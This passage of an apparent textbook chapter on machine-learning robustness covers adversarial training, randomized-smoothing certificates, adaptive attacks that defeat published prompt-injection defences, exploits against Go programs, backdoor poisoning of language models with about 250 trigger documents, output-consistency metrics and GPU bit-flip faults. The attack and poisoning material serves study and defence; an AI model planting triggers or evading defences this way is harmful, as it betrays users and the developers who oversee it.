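The obvious remedy is to train on the worst inputs that a search can find. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as a single objective. With $\theta$ for the parameters, it is

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \ell\big(h_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

The inner maximum represents the attacker's choice of change, and the outer minimum represents the developer's choice of parameters. For each training picture, the algorithm starts from a random change in the allowed set $\Delta$ and takes several small steps that raise the loss, moving the change back into $\Delta$ whenever a step leaves it. It then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered picture, keeping the original label.

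Mądry and colleagues trained a network this way on the small pictures of CIFAR-10, allowing each pixel value to change by up to 8 out of 255 brightness levels.

| Test of the same network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unaltered pictures | 87.3% |
| One-step search | 56.1% |
| 7-step search | 50.0% |
| 20-step search | 45.8% |
| 7-step search on a separately trained copy | 64.2% |

Testing with only the one-step search would have overstated the network's robustness by at least ten points. The last row gives the result for a simulated attacker who lacks the network's parameters and prepares the altered pictures on a similar network. Hiding the parameters helped somewhat, but many of the altered pictures still fooled the network.

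To check whether a longer search would lower the figure further, Mądry and colleagues restarted theirs from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. The results differed very little. They conjectured that no other attack based on the same derivatives would do much better. A year later, Athalye and colleagues tried their own attacks on the method and measured 47% accuracy, which did not refute the claim.

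The protection lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by about eight points, from the 95.2% that the same type of network reached with ordinary training. The protection also requires a large network, because small ones trained against the strong search assigned every picture to the same class. Networks trained only against a large one-step change learned to recognise that kind of alteration but had no resistance to a longer search.

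The protection also does not extend far beyond the set of changes used in training. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) report a recent replication in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. Again using changes of 8 levels, they measured robust accuracy of 0.7% after ordinary training and 61.6% after adversarial training. At 16 levels, the adversarially trained network's accuracy fell to 14.2%. The 61.6% does not show progress over the 45.8% from 2017, because Crawford and colleagues used a targeted attack, which is harder to carry out.

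### Defects of the fit, or real but fragile features

Researchers still disagree about why accurate models have such inputs. On one view, they are defects of the fit, because training determines a model's behaviour where there are data and leaves irregular blind spots elsewhere. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (Davis, 2024), a LessWrong essay, describes an experiment by Gilmer and colleagues that supports this view. They trained a network to tell apart points on two spheres, one inside the other, in a space of many dimensions. After training on a million points, the network made no mistakes on 10 million random test points, but its boundary between the spheres was wrong along most axes, so there were still points it would misclassify.

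Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that the model has often learned something true. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$, and let a feature $f$ be any number computed from the input, scaled to average zero. The feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robust if it still does so after the worst allowed change:

$$\text{useful: }\ \mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,]>0,\qquad \text{robust: }\ \mathbb{E}\big[\min_{\delta\in\Delta}\, y f(x+\delta)\big]>0.$$

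A faint texture that accompanies cats in photographs could be useful but not robust. Ordinary training still rewards the model for using it.

To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues altered each CIFAR-10 training picture slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, and then labelled the picture with that class. A person would see, for example, a dog labelled "ship". They trained a new network on only these pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. It got 63.3% right, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. In a harder version, all pictures of the same class got the same wrong label, so a network that relied on the visible shapes would misclassify ordinary pictures. The new network still got 43.7% right. If the alterations had only exploited quirks of the first network, the second could not have learned to recognise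 real dogs and ships from them. If different networks learn the same features, that would also explain why an attack prepared on one model often works on another.

Ilyas and colleagues did not rule out other causes, and Crawford and colleagues found that both accounts are partly right. Crawford's group trained four more copies of each network from different random starts and showed them the pictures that had fooled the original. If the copies' outputs also shifted, the alteration had changed a real feature of the data, and if they hardly shifted, it had exploited a flaw specific to the original network. About half of the successful alterations left the copies almost unaffected when the changes were a single brightness level, but only 0.1% did at eight levels.

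The two causes call for different remedies. Comparing several copies of a model can expose a blind spot that only one of them has, but it does little against fragile features, which the copies share. The developer has to rule out those features, as adversarial training does through its choice of $\Delta$. The LessWrong essay cites work by Gaziv and colleagues in which attacks on adversarially trained networks also changed what people reported seeing in briefly shown pictures, while random changes of the same size did not. Those networks apparently relied on features closer to the ones people use.

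Neither account has settled the question. Gorton and Lewis (2025) suggest in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that adversarial examples arise because a network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features overlap and many small changes to neighbouring ones add up. In toy networks, changing the overlap changed the vulnerability, and changing the vulnerability changed the overlap. For a real image network, they could show only that adversarial training seems to reduce the overlap, which they had to measure indirectly.

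### Certificates from random noise

An attack that fails proves little, so some researchers look for a guarantee. The method of Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, works with a classifier $f$ of any design. Instead of asking $f$ about the picture $x$ once, the software adds random noise to many copies of $x$, asks $f$ about each and takes the most common answer. This vote defines a new, smoothed classifier:

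$$g(x)=\arg\max_{c}\ P\big(f(x+\varepsilon)=c\big),\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I),$$

where $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise. A small change to $x$ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies slightly, and most of the new cloud overlaps the old one, so the vote can't swing far. Cohen and colleagues proved that the winner stays the same for every change with an $\ell_2$ size below

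$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

Here $p_A$ is the probability of the winning class, $p_B$ is that of the runner-up, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For noise of 0.5 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1,

$$R=\frac{0.5}{2}\,(1.28+1.28)\approx 0.64.$$

Even the worst change of that size lowers the winner's probability only from 0.9 to 0.5. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, such a change could alter one value by about 163 of the 255 levels, or 1,000 values by about 5 levels each.

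The software cannot compute $p_A$ exactly, so it estimates it. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the winner and another 100,000 to find a value that $p_A$ exceeds with 99.9% confidence. This took 110 seconds for each ImageNet picture. They certified correct answers for 49% of the pictures at a radius of 0.5, using a classifier with an ordinary accuracy of 67%. At a radius of 3 they needed stronger noise, and the certified share fell to 12% and ordinary accuracy to 44%.

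A certificate guarantees less than a buyer might assume. It guarantees only that the smoothed classifier's answer for one input stays the same within the radius. That answer may still be wrong, and the guarantee doesn't cover $f$ used alone. There is also a chance of up to 0.1% that the estimate was wrong, and an attacker may be able to make the vote so close that the software declines to answer. Changes larger than the radius aren't covered even if they are invisible. For example, an invisible change of eight levels in every value of a CIFAR-10 picture has an $\ell_2$ size of about 1.74, which is beyond the radius. Rotating a picture usually moves it far outside the radius too. The formula has no meaning for a reworded refund message, since this kind of noise can't be added to words.

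Other methods avoid sampling. Kohli and colleagues describe one that passes a box containing every allowed input through the network layer by layer, then checks the range of possible outputs. If every output in that range is correct, the network is proved correct for every allowed input. But as the box passes through the layers, it comes to include values the network can't produce, so the method may fail to prove a property that the network has.

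### Testing a defence against an attacker who knows it

Most defences come without a proof, and many have looked strong only because their developers tested them with an unsuitable attack. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, whose developers claimed robustness to an attacker with full access. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that the derivative that guides the attacker's search was missing, random or numerically useless, for instance because the defence rounded the input first. The search stalled even though harmful inputs still existed. When Athalye and colleagues replaced the troublesome step with a smooth approximation, or averaged over the randomness, they defeated six defences completely and the seventh partly, within the limits each defence's developers had set.

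They also listed signs of a stalled search that a tester can look for:

- A one-step search succeeds more often than a longer one.
- An attacker without the parameters does better than one who has them.
- Random sampling finds failures that the guided search misses.
- A larger allowed change does not raise the success rate.
- The attack sometimes fails even with no limit on the change.

Each sign shows that the attack is weak and is no evidence that the defence works. A defence that shows none of the five signs may still be breakable, as Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*. The defender has to show that no attack works, because a single successful one is enough to break the defence.

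Researchers relearned this with language models. Many developers tested their defences on fixed lists of known attacks, which cannot adapt to the defence being tested. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 published defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although most were originally reported to have near-zero attack success rates. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) bases every figure on an adaptive adversary who knows the defence, and identifies the one defence for which this was not feasible.

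The size of the gap is harder to measure. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested defences for a 4-billion-parameter model against text planted in the material it reads. Attackers' highest success rate, averaged over the defences, was 21.7% with fixed attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones. But the fixed attacks covered 420 cases, while the adaptive ones covered only 40 that the researchers had picked as vulnerable, so the selection may explain part of the difference.

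Limits on what a model can do hold up better than attempts to recognise hostile text. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) combines a text defence with a proved limit on who can authorise actions. The text defence stopped 94% of a fixed set of attacks and did modestly worse against adaptive ones, which sometimes changed the task or the format of a reply. None of the 12 adaptive attempts to authorise an action succeeded, though the proof is stronger evidence than such a small sample. The shop could apply the same principle by having its order system block any refund after day 30, whatever the model decides.

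### Go programs that lose to a weaker opponent

Attackers can make more than small changes to an input. In the board game Go, they can play any legal move, and a good program should be able to handle it. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports on an attack against KataGo, a program that plays better than any human. The researchers trained an opponent specifically to beat KataGo, using less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 97% of its games. Its strategy also worked against two other strong programs, ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero. Letting KataGo search further ahead made the attack harder, but it still worked when KataGo examined up to 10 million positions per move.

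FAR.AI chose Go because it expected Go programs to be unusually hard to exploit. These programs are built to beat an opponent, and they learn by playing millions of games. But they play mostly against versions of themselves, so they don't learn to answer strange strategies that they never try. The result is evidence against the idea that a system becomes robust simply by becoming very good.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tests three ways to repair the programs: training on hand-made positions from the known attack, repeated rounds of training against new adversaries, and a different network design. Some of the repaired programs withstood the attacks already known, so they would have passed a test that only replayed the old games. But none withstood a new adversary trained against the repaired program. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably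 were variants of the old one, which exploits groups of stones that form a ring.

### Poisoned training data

An attacker may also act before the model exists, by planting examples in the training data so that the model misbehaves, often only when its input contains a particular trigger. This is called data poisoning. Language models are exposed to it because their developers collect text from the open web, where anyone can publish. Attackers can also publish a harmful software package under a name that coding models tend to invent.

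Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that a larger training set did not dilute the effect of poisoned documents. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included documents meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. About 250 of these documents were enough at every size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The number of documents an outsider could place is therefore a better guide to this risk than their share of the training data.

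An ordinary test is unlikely to reveal the planted behaviour, because its inputs don't contain the trigger and the model's score stays normal. Searching for an unknown trigger is much harder than searching for a small change to a picture, because the tester has no starting point and the phrase could take any form. Gibberish is a simple behaviour to plant, and the experiments don't show whether so few documents would be enough for a subtler one, or for models much larger than 13 billion parameters.

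## Measuring how much outputs change when inputs barely change

Most small changes to an input come from ordinary use, not from attackers. Customers mistype, write "money back" instead of "refund", or send the same message twice. The shop needs to measure how much its decisions vary as a result, and the method depends on whether the input is a number or text.

### A bound for numbers, and its limits for text

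For numerical inputs, mathematicians have an exact definition of a predictable response. A function $f$ has a Lipschitz bound with constant $L$ if

$$|f(x)-f(x')|\;\le\;L\,\|x-x'\|\qquad\text{for all inputs }x,x'.$$

The output then never moves more than $L$ times as far as the input. The linear model from the discussion of attacks has 10,000 weights of size 0.02. If the distance between two inputs is measured as the largest change to any one value, $L$ is 200 for this model, so changing every value by 0.01 moves the output by at most 2.

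A classifier's answer jumps from one class to another, so testers apply the bound to the scores behind the answer. If the winning score leads by a margin $m$, and that lead has the constant $L$, no input change smaller than $m/L$ can alter the answer. The noise certificates of Cohen and colleagues follow the same rule. In the example with noise of 0.5, the lead on the normal curve was 2.56 and its constant is $2/0.5=4$, so the radius is again $2.56/4=0.64$. Multiplying the constants of a deep network's layers gives a valid $L$, but usually one far too large to be useful.

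Text has no distance that would make such a bound meaningful. "I sent it back on day 30" and "I sent it back on day 31" differ by one character but need opposite decisions, while "Please refund my order" and "I'd like my money back" share only one word and need the same decision. Testers instead list inputs that should get equally good answers and check whether each answer is right. This loses the guarantee a bound would give, because the result covers only the wordings they tried.

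### The noise floor

The tester should first send the identical input several times and record how often the answers differ. This rate is the noise floor. Suppose the refund model decides a certain message correctly 90% of the time. Two runs on that message then disagree with probability $2\times 0.9\times 0.1=18\%$. If decisions on the original and a reworded version differ 20% of the time, the rewording may have had almost no effect, although 20% would look alarming without the noise floor for comparison.

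Some of the noise is deliberate, because the software usually picks each token partly by chance. A setting called temperature controls how much. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should produce the same text, but often it doesn't. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by Horace He, describes 1,000 runs of the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature zero. The model, a version of Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters, produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 continued with Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

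The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ gives 0 because rounding drops the 0.1, but $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ gives 0.1. A language model's probabilities come from very long sums. To save time, a server processes users' requests in batches, and its software divides the sums differently for large and small batches. The last digits of the probabilities therefore depend on how many other people are using the server. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes the final step, in which two tokens are nearly tied and a difference in the last digit makes the model pick the other one. The model then generates the rest of its text from a different beginning.

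Thinking Machines Lab found that outputs vary for reasons beyond the one many engineers had blamed, the unpredictable order in which parallel processors finish their work. Repeating one matrix multiplication on the same data gives exactly the same result every time. The server would also return the same outputs if it received exactly the same set of requests, but no user controls what the others send. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) concludes that fixing the random seed removes the noise from sampling but not from how requests are batched.

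Engineers can remove the batch effect by keeping the order of additions the same for every batch size. With that change, all 1,000 texts about Feynman came out identical. In a separate trial with a smaller model, the change increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42, even after some tuning. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that two independent training runs produced identical curves once SGLang, a program for running language models, ran deterministically.

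A repeatable system is easier to test, because any change in its output after a rewording must come from the rewording. But it isn't necessarily more robust. The shop's model could refuse a valid claim on every run, then approve it as soon as the customer adds a comma. If the shop uses an outside company's server, it probably can't control the batches, so it should measure the noise floor with the settings and traffic its customers will encounter.

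### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

With several tries for each input, a tester can calculate two quite different success rates. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ tries succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all $k$ succeed. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, estimate both from $n$ recorded tries, of which $c$ were correct, by drawing $k$ of them at random without putting any back:

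$$\text{pass@}k=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},\qquad \text{pass\textasciicircum}k=\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

Here $\binom{a}{b}$ is the number of ways to choose $b$ things from $a$, and it is zero when $b$ is larger than $a$.

Suppose the refund model decides a message correctly in five tries out of six. Pass@1 is $5/6$, or 83%. Any four of the six tries include at least one correct decision, so pass@4 is 100%. Only five of the 15 ways to choose four tries leave out the wrong decision, so pass^4 is $5/15$, or 33%.

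Raising $5/6$ to the fourth power would give 48%, but this method overstates consistency on average, because chance errors in the measured rate raise its fourth power more than they lower it. The correct formula gives only coarse results for a single message. A second mistake in six tries lowers pass^4 from 33% to 7%, and a third lowers it to zero, so the figure is useful only when the tester averages it over many messages.

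The right rate depends on how the tries will be used. A programmer who asks a model for four programs and keeps one that passes the tests can use pass@4. The shop's customers each get one decision and cannot pick the best of four, so the shop should use pass^k.

### Easy questions, asked 16 times

Kelly and colleagues at Google applied these measures to questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Their benchmark has 544 prompts in 136 families, each with an original prompt and three variants. The variants rename things, reorder clauses or alter the picture, but require the same skill and are equally difficult. The right answer may change within a family, so the benchmark tests whether the answers stay equally good rather than identical.

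Eighteen models attempted every prompt six times. The strictest score, family pass^4, is the product of the pass^4 values of a family's four prompts. It estimates how often a model would get all 16 tries right, four at each prompt. For comparison, the last column below shows single-try accuracy raised to the 16th power.

| Model | One try | Four tries at one prompt | All 16 tries in a family | All 16, if errors were independent |
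|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% | 70% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% | 0.2% |

The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try but averaged only 85.8% when all 16 tries for a family of prompts had to succeed. Independent errors would cause a much larger drop. If every try failed with probability 3% regardless of the others, a model would pass only $0.97^{16}=61\%$ of families. The models make about that many mistakes but pass far more families, so the mistakes must cluster on particular prompts. A model that always failed the same 3% of prompts and never failed the rest would miss about 16 prompts. It would therefore fail at most 16 of the 136 families and pass at least 88%, which is close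 to the best models' average.

Pan and colleagues describe a related mistake in multi-agent systems. Agents built on the same model tend to fail on the same cases, so multiplying their separate reliabilities also gives the wrong overall reliability.

Failures cluster by prompt much more than by family. For Gemini 4 Carbon, multiplying the results on the four prompts as if they were independent predicts 77.4% for a family, close to the actual 80.5%. Among the 12 best models, between 61% and 85% of the families with any failure had exactly one prompt that the model failed, while it solved the other three on all six tries. The model evidently had the skill the family tested, such as counting mugs. Models from different companies also often fail the same variant. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, and 78 of the 108 tries at it failed. The other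 three prompts together had 11 failed tries.

On average across the models, about half of the shortfall in the family score came from prompts that a model failed all six times, and the rest came from prompts where its results varied. Asking again or taking a majority vote can help when results vary, but not when a prompt always fails. A tester can find the prompts that always fail only by trying other wordings and pictures.

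These scores don't estimate how often the models fail on everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts and variants on which at least one of several earlier models had failed. They chose these before most of the 18 models came out, which makes the comparison between models fairer. People also got about 9% of the original prompts wrong, and nobody measured how people would do on 16 tries. A refusal to answer counts as a failure, which lowered Claude Opus 5.5's family score by 4.4 points. That rule is reasonable for a question about coffee mugs, but in the refund shop, a model that passes a doubtful case to an employee has behaved well, and Pan and colleagues would count that as a success.

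### Agents with reworded tasks and failing tools

An agent's actions can vary as well as its answers. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents built on 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. One benchmark, GAIA, has 165 questions that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. The other, τ-bench, simulates airline customer service, including refunds. Earlier checks had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the group used the other 26.

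Each agent attempted every task five times in its original form. GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each task in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. In another condition, the test software injected faults such as timeouts and server errors into 20% of the agents' calls to models and tools. A further condition changed data formats, for example from 14:00 to 2:00 PM.

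To measure how steady the results were, the group defined outcome consistency over $T$ tasks, where $\hat p_t$ is the share of successful runs on task $t$:

$$C_{\text{out}}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\,1-4\,\hat p_t\,(1-\hat p_t)\,\big].$$

A task scores 1 if the agent always solves it or never does, 0.36 if the agent succeeds in four runs out of five, and 0.04 if it succeeds in three. An agent with 60% accuracy therefore scores 1 if it always solves the same 60% of tasks, but 0.04 if it solves each task in three runs out of five. The first kind of agent is easier to manage, because the shop can find out which cases it gets wrong and give those to an employee. The score is rough with only five runs, since even an agent that succeeded by coin toss would average 0.2.

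Prompt robustness compares the accuracy on paraphrased tasks with the accuracy on the originals:

$$R_{\text{prompt}}=\min\!\left(\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{para}}}{\text{Acc}_0},\,1\right).$$

An agent whose success rate falls from 80% to 72% scores 0.9. The formula compares two averages, so changes that cancel out don't affect the score. If a rewording makes an agent fail ten tasks it used to solve and solve ten it used to fail, the score is a perfect 1.

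The study has 12 measures in all. Some compare the kinds of actions an agent takes from run to run, their order, and the time and money they use. Others compare the confidence an agent reports after each task with the result. Still others count rule violations, such as a refund of the wrong amount, and grade their severity. Rabanser and colleagues keep the safety measures out of the overall reliability score because an average could hide a rare disaster.

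Over the 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily, while overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low, even for the newest models. Agents tended to choose similar actions from run to run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as large ones, possibly because a large model can approach a task in more ways. The agents' stated confidence came closer to their real success rates, but on GAIA it did not get better at distinguishing the tasks they failed from the ones they completed.

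Surprisingly, most agents coped well with faulty tools and changed data formats, but many lost accuracy when given a rephrased task. One plausible reason is that an agent can detect a timeout and try again or use another tool, but gets no signal when it has misread a request. Rephrasing reduced accuracy more on GAIA than on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench leaves an agent few possible actions, so a slight misreading does little harm, whereas on the open web it can lead the agent into an entirely different search.

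The comparison is less even than it looks, however. In the pseudocode that the group published, the test software itself retries a faulty call up to three times, with chances of recovery of 30%, 50% and 70%. The share of calls that end in a lasting fault is then only

$$0.2\times 0.7\times 0.5\times 0.3=2.1\%.$$

The paraphrases, by contrast, affected the whole task. The paper's filter removed only formatting debris and very short texts, so some paraphrases may have lost a detail that the agent needed. The results show that rewording can hurt agents that look robust in other ways, but they don't establish that agents would cope with tools that fail 20% of the time.

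Rabanser and colleagues name further limits. The two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do, and the group ran each with a single scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools. The group used language models to judge safety violations, and some of those judgments may be wrong. It tested only some of the data format changes that agents encounter in use. It also set the temperature to zero wherever the model allowed, which may make the agents look steadier than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy.

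### Older results on formatting, and a dispute about scoring

Several years earlier, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) documented language models' sensitivity to wording in cruder form in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. They changed only the punctuation, spacing, capital letters and numbering around a task, for instance by replacing a colon with a dash. They defined the spread as the accuracy with the best format minus the accuracy with the worst. The spread reached 76 percentage points for LLaMA-2-13B on one task. With ten random formats per task, the median spread over 53 tasks and several models was 7.5 points. Testing more formats could only have widened the spread, since it depends on the two extremes.

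The effect persisted in larger models, with more worked examples in the prompt, and after training to follow instructions. The format could also change which model looked better. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points, switching formats gave the other a lead of at least two points about 14% of the time. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews later work with similar results for paraphrases, including a 45-point gap between the best and worst prompts for the chat version of LLaMA-2-70B.

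Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, replied that much of this sensitivity came from the scoring. Many older tests ignored what the model wrote and checked only which permitted answer it assigned the highest probability, as Sclar and colleagues mostly did. Others checked for exact wording. On one set of multiple-choice science questions, the accuracy of the model Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across 12 prompt templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged whether the written answers were correct, the standard deviation fell to half a point.

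The scoring clearly inflated the older figures, but the remaining sensitivity is not negligible. Hua and colleagues had people check answers to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks, and only 73% of the questions got the same verdict under all 12 templates. On a set of very hard science questions, the share was 52%. They take these results to mean that the template matters little, which is right for an average score. But for more than a quarter of the questions, the template or chance determined whether the answer was correct. Part of this variation may be the batch noise described above, because the study relied on temperature zero to make the outputs repeatable.

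*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of how language models make decisions, checked its rewordings more strictly by requiring two other models to agree that each one kept the original's meaning and constraints. Of 285 rewordings, 262 passed. Rewording caused no statistically reliable shift in the choices of the four tested models. This is a good sign for newer models, but the study measured how often they made one kind of choice, not their accuracy, and individual choices could have changed in both directions without changing the overall rate.

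Changes in opposite directions can cancel out, so a tester can count, for each case, how often rewording made a right answer wrong and how often it made a wrong answer right, then compare both counts with those from repeated runs of the same prompt. The same comparison is useful for generated code, which can also change with the prompt's wording.

### Whether better models will remove the problem

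Two agents with equal but imperfect accuracy can differ in whether anyone can predict their failures. A model that never made a mistake would be perfectly consistent, so improving accuracy could eventually eliminate inconsistency. Rabanser and colleagues accept this but think it matters little in practice, because agents are still far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks and researchers keep writing harder ones.

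The newest results support the optimists more than that study did. The study's most recent model dates from May 2026, and several later models did much better on *Humanity's First Exam* than their predecessors. The family score rose from 83.4% for GPT-6 Astra to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra, and from 49.7% for Claude Fable 5.1 to 73.7% for Claude Fable 5.2. GPT-6.2 Astra also varies very little between runs, since its score for four tries at one prompt is only 0.3 points below its score for one try. Most of its remaining failures are on prompts it gets wrong every time.

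Progress is uneven, though. Google's flagship Gemini 4 Carbon had a lower family score than the mid-range Gemini 4 Neon. Longer reasoning helped greatly with some skills and barely with others. When Kelly and colleagues reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its family score fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on visual tasks. Errors in reading the picture made up 73% of all wrong answers, so more reasoning alone is unlikely to close the gap.

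The share of families with at least one failure in 16 tries is at most 16 times the error rate of a single try, however the errors cluster. An error rate of 0.06% would therefore guarantee a family score of at least 99%. GPT-6.2 Astra's error rate on these questions is 2.2%, more than 30 times as high. Even at 0.06%, the guarantee would hold only for prompts like those in the test, and the shop's model could still fail every time on a particular phrasing.

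## Finding and containing hardware faults

A model can also get an ordinary, clearly worded case wrong because a chip stored or computed a number incorrectly. Any one chip rarely does this, but training a large language model takes thousands of chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), running for weeks or months. A chip that computes wrongly often gives no sign of it.

### Fault classes and symptoms

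Engineers classify hardware faults by how long they last. A transient fault disturbs a single operation and then disappears, as when a cosmic ray flips a bit. A permanent fault remains, as when a wire is stuck at 1 whatever signal it should carry. An intermittent fault is a lasting defect that takes effect only under some conditions. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) describes circuits that are slightly too slow. They work at most voltages and clock speeds, but at others a signal arrives late and the next part of the chip picks up a wrong value. Factory tests miss some of these defects, while others appear early in use or as the chip ages.

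*SiliFuzz* (2021) presents a tool for finding defective processors. It distinguishes defects in individual chips from design bugs, which every chip of a given design shares. Comparing two chips of the same design can expose a defect in one of them but not a design bug, because both chips have it.

*SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of GPUs at the technology company ByteDance, describes three possible outcomes of a fault. The program may crash, the hardware or software may detect an error it cannot repair and stop the program, or the program may continue with a wrong value, which is silent data corruption. These outcomes can overlap, because a silent error can cause a crash later. In one ByteDance case, a GPU computed part of a table wrongly, and the program stopped several lines further on with a message about mismatched array sizes, although the code at that point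 was correct. Engineers usually suspect a software bug in such cases and may spend weeks looking for one.

### What error-correcting memory catches

Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits with the data. The common type repairs one wrong bit in a block and detects two. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) lists the errors that get past it: three or more wrong bits, errors on unprotected connections, and errors during computation. If a flipped bit turns the shop's stored 12 days into 44, the memory can restore the 12. But if the processor wrongly computes 44, the memory stores 44 with matching check bits and protects the wrong number.

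Error correction in memory sometimes misses even a single flipped bit. In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found a number in GPU memory that had changed by one bit between when a program saved it and when it read it back, without any response from the error correction. Clean hardware logs are therefore weak evidence of correct arithmetic. Zheng and colleagues found that memory error counts did not correlate with silent corruption, and that the defective GPUs ran at normal clock speeds and temperatures.

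### One flipped bit in bfloat16

Many language models compute in a 16-bit number format called bfloat16. It has one sign bit $s$, eight exponent bits that encode a whole number $e$, and seven fraction bits that encode a whole number $f$. An ordinary value is

$$v=(-1)^s\times 2^{\,e-127}\times\Big(1+\frac{f}{128}\Big).$$

For 0.5, $s=0$, $e=126$ and $f=0$. The effect of a flip depends enormously on which bit it hits:

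| Flipped bit | Stored bits | Value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 01111110 0000000 | 0.5 |
| Lowest fraction bit | 0 01111110 0000001 | 0.5039 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0 01111110 1000000 | 0.75 |
| Sign bit | 1 01111110 0000000 | −0.5 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 0 01111111 0000000 | 1 |
| Second-highest exponent bit | 0 00111110 0000000 | 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Highest exponent bit | 0 11111110 0000000 | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |

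*TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule for bit flips in the exponent. With the exponent bits numbered from $j=0$ (lowest) to $7$ (highest), flipping bit $j$ multiplies the value by $2^{2^j}$ if the bit was 0 and divides it by the same factor if the bit was 1. Of the 16 possible flips in 0.5, only the one in the highest exponent bit gives a result larger than 1. Every value with magnitude below 2 has a 0 in that bit, so it is vulnerable to the same flip.

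Most flips have little or no effect because a network adds up thousands of products at a time. If a sum is about 10, bfloat16 stores it in steps of 0.0625, so an error of 0.0039 in one term usually disappears in the rounding. Even if the 0.5 shrinks to almost nothing, the sum changes by only 5%, and the most probable next token may well stay the same. A term of $1.7\times10^{38}$, however, is so large that the other terms no longer affect the sum. The next multiplication may exceed the largest number the format can hold and give infinity, and further arithmetic can turn that into NaN ("not a number"), which spreads to every result computed from it.

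Altenbernd and colleagues trained a language model with 60 million parameters while flipping bits in the inputs to matrix multiplications in one out of ten steps, testing each bit position separately. Flips in the sign and fraction bits had no measurable effect after 1,000 steps. Flips in the two middle exponent bits raised the model's loss, and flips in the three highest produced NaN.

### How often it happens

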